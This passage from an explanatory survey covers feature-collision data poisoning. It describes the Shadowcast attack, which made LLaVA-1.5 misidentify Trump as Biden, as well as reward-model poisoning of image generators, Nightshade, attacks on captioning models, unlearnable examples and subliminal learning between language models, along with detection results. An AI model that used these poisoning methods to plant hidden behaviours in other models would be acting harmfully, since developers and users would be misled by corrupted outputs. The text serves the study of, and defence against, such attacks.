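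The victim model was trained on 3,500 clean image descriptions plus the poisons. Its image encoder, which the attacker also had, stayed frozen, while training updated a small set of weights added to the language model. With 50 poisons, more than 95% of the model's answers about photographs of Trump named Biden instead of Trump. In a second task, also with 50 poisons, the model mistook a check-engine light for a low-fuel light more than 80% of the time.

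Xu and colleagues measured these rates on 200 photographs per subject that the attacker had not used. The poisons therefore changed the model's answers about the subject, not just about one photograph. This is probably because a good encoder places photographs of the same person close together, so poisons near some of them are also near the others.

Proposition 1 covers only linear heads, so it doesn't apply to the language model that the victim trained here. Only an exact collision still forces the model to treat the poison and the target alike. This may be why Shadowcast and the other recent attacks described below match images one to one, as feature collision does, instead of building a polytope.

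Xu and colleagues also made poisons on two other vision-language models, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, whose image encoders differ from LLaVA-1.5's. These poisons were less successful against LLaVA-1.5, but the attack generally still worked. The success rate rose with the number of poisons in every case except one, an attempt to make the model describe junk food as healthy.

That is better transfer than the classic attacks usually achieved from a single surrogate. Part of the difference may come from targeting a subject rather than a single image, since a poison that misses one photograph of Trump in the victim's feature space may still land near another. The attacker also added up to 200 poisons to a fairly small dataset. The encoder stayed frozen in all the LLaVA-1.5 experiments, so they tested transfer to a victim with a different encoder, but not to one that updates its encoder.

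### Reward models

Duan and colleagues used feature collision to poison reward models. Suppose the attacker wants an image generator to draw strawberries whenever someone asks for fruit. The attacker submits two pictures of fruit without strawberries for people to compare, and makes one clearly better. The better picture has small pixel changes that give it the features of a picture with strawberries. Annotators honestly prefer it, and the reward model learns to score strawberry features highly when the prompt mentions fruit.

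The victim froze an encoder from CLIP or BLIP, another vision-language model, and trained a small non-linear head on top, so this case is close to the classic one. The attacker knew the encoder. Poisons made up 2% of the preference data, and each pixel changed by at most 8 intensity steps. Across six attacks and two reward models, the poisoned models scored images with the attacker's concept higher in 88% to 100% of test pairs, compared with 8% to 56% for the clean models.

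Duan and colleagues then used the poisoned reward models to tune two generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. In 11 of 12 cases, the attacker's concept appeared in 52% to 93% of the images for the chosen prompts. The attempt to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw cats in anime style succeeded only 2% of the time, even though the reward model had learned to score such images higher. The generator almost never produced them unprompted, so the reward model had few examples to reinforce.

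They also attacked a tuning method that trains the generator directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Here the attacker matched features in the generator's own frozen image encoder. The concept appeared in 41% to 97% of images in 11 cases and in 16% for the anime cats. Collisions can therefore work in a generator's encoder as well as in a CLIP-type one. But the attacker had the victim's encoder in both sets of experiments, so the experiments don't measure how much of the success depends on sharing it.

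The filters that catch collision poisons in classifiers are harder to use on preference data, because it has no class labels for a k-NN filter to compare and a picture with strawberry features still fits the prompt "fruit". Duan and colleagues tried six detectors that look for unusual features or rewards. When they set the detectors to flag 5% of clean pairs, none caught more than 24% of the poisons.

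### Nightshade and image generators

Nightshade (2024) targets image generators at an earlier stage, when they learn from captioned pictures. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) use it as an example of clean-label poisoning in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*. The attacker might alter a picture of a cat, captioned "cat", so that its features resemble those of a statue. A generator trained on enough such pictures starts to draw statues when asked for a cat. The attacker corrupts one concept at a time because even a huge dataset may contain few pictures of any particular concept.

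Duan and colleagues compared their attack with Nightshade, again with 2% poisons. After fine-tuning on the poisoned data, SDXL produced the attacker's concept in 44% to 91% of images, depending on the concept, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced it in 52% to 94%. The clean generators produced it in at most 27%.

The evidence on whether Nightshade needs the victim's own encoder is mixed. Wu and colleagues, from the lab that developed Nightshade, write that clean-label poisons made for one generator probably have little effect on others, because the attacker has to know the features of the model being trained. Yet Nightshade's original evaluation reported substantial transfer between different generators. One possible explanation is that an autoencoder has to keep enough detail to rebuild the picture, so the features of two autoencoders may differ less than those of two classifiers. Computing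 the features of Nightshade images with a second generator's autoencoder would test this.

Artists can also use Nightshade to discourage companies from training on their work. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) uses LightShed, a model designed to suppress an image's content and bring out patterns in how it was altered, to study the changes Nightshade makes. If those patterns are regular enough, a developer could detect the poisoned images without knowing which features the attacker had matched.

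### Captioning models

Wu and colleagues used feature matching to attack the models that write captions for training images. Their survey of image generators included eight that were released since August 2023 with documentation of their captions. The developers of all eight used vision-language models to write the captions, and six used a public model.

The attacker alters a photograph of a statue until the captioning model's encoder gives it the features of a cat. The captioning model then describes it as a cat, and the generator trains on a picture of a statue with the caption "cat". The captioning model is already trained, so its encoder is completely frozen.

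The generator's own features no longer matter, because the caption is wrong. The same captioned images corrupted three generators of different designs, which failed to draw the requested concept in 94% to 99% of test images, compared with about 9% for a clean generator. A smaller generator trained from scratch on such data failed in 97%. These results are consistent with the failure of collision poisons against networks trained from scratch, because collision poisons, unlike these images, keep their correct labels.

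The captioning stage measures more directly whether a feature match carries over between current encoders, because it involves no training. When the attacker used one captioning model's encoder, the altered images fooled other models less than 1% of the time. Wu and colleagues then matched features in eight public CLIP-type encoders at once.

| Captioning model | Wrong captions when the attacker has its encoder | Wrong captions when the attacker uses eight public encoders |
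|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 89% | 73% |
| BLIP-3 | 93% | 81% |
| CogVLM | 91% | 19% |

The comparison favours the eight-encoder attack, because the first column averages 25 pairs of concepts and the second uses only the four easiest. That attack also used a different optimisation method, so the additional encoders may not explain all of the improvement over 1%. Still, the pattern resembles the classifier experiments, in which a single surrogate substituted poorly for the victim's extractor and a large ensemble did better.

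Wu and colleagues attribute CogVLM's resistance to its newer encoder, which was trained differently from the eight the attacker used. Commercial captioning services from Microsoft and Google gave wrong captions for 42% and 45% of the images, respectively.

The transfer rate below 1% seems at odds with Shadowcast, in which poisons made on a single model often worked on another. The difference may be whether the victim trains on the poisoned images. An attack on an already trained captioning model succeeds only if the model names the wrong object, so a small shift in features is not enough. In Shadowcast, the language model trains on the poisons and could learn to associate even a small shift with the attacker's text.

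A second encoder can also expose the altered images. A filter that measured how well each image matched its caption removed all the altered images and 5% of the clean ones. But when the attacker also designed the images to pass this check, the filter caught only 6% of them. A second encoder is therefore useful mainly if the attacker doesn't know which one the developer will use.

### When freezing protects the victim

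Freezing the extractor can also help attackers with goals other than targeted misclassification. In *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022) matched features in a known pre-trained extractor to make a classifier reveal more about which images it had trained on. They describe their correctly labelled poisons as acting like mislabelled images in feature space. However, a frozen extractor can make the victim safer against attacks that aim to lower accuracy on all images.

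Lu and colleagues tested *unlearnable examples*, an indiscriminate attack that slightly alters every training image. The alterations are easy to associate with the labels, so a network can fit the training set by recognising them instead of learning what the images show. It then does badly on unaltered test images. The table gives the drop in CIFAR-10 accuracy in percentage points.

| What the victim trained | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
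|---|---|---|
| Head only, on a frozen extractor | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Whole network, from pre-trained weights | 26.4 | 29.0 |
| Whole network, from random weights | 74.8 | 75.5 |

The figures for random weights are less directly comparable because they come from an earlier paper by other researchers. The gap between the first two rows is still large, and it runs in the opposite direction from feature collision, where training the extractor usually helps the victim.

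A model whose extractor can change during training is less vulnerable to feature collisions but more vulnerable to unlearnable examples. Unlearnable examples work best when the network can learn new features that respond to the alterations. A frozen extractor can't learn them, so the head can only use features that already describe ordinary image content. A collision depends on a flaw already in the extractor, which further training can correct.

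Lu and colleagues also tested indiscriminate attacks that added poisons equal to 3% of the clean data. When they inserted poisoned feature vectors directly, without making images to produce them, the head's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 53.1%. A linear head is therefore easy to poison if the attacker can choose any features. But normal-looking images with those features were hard to find. The researchers' best attack that kept pixel values in the normal range lowered accuracy by only 6.3 points.

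A targeted attacker has an easier task than an indiscriminate one. The required features belong to a real photograph, the target, so an image can have them. The attacker also has to change the classification of only one photograph, rather than thousands. The same frozen extractor can therefore be vulnerable to a targeted attack and still protect against an indiscriminate one.

### A comparison with language models

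Shared weights also matter in *subliminal learning*, which Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025. They gave a language model a preference, such as liking owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those numbers also came to like owls, but generally only if both had started from the same base model. The second model's weights changed during training, so the models needed to share initial weights, not frozen ones. Work on "phantom transfer" in 2026 reported that hidden traits could pass between different model families, so shared weights aren't necessary for every attack of this kind. Neither result involves matching image features, so neither is evidence about feature collision.

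### Experiments but no documented incidents

No one has publicly documented a feature-collision poison causing harm in a deployed system. Wu and colleagues fooled commercial captioning services, but they used the resulting captions to poison only their own generators. They reported the weakness to both providers, and Microsoft replied that it had no security impact.

The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Artists can apply Nightshade to pictures before posting them, so some scraped datasets may already contain poisons built by feature matching. Without access to the model's training data, an outsider would struggle to trace a mistake to those pictures, and the developer might not notice the mistake.
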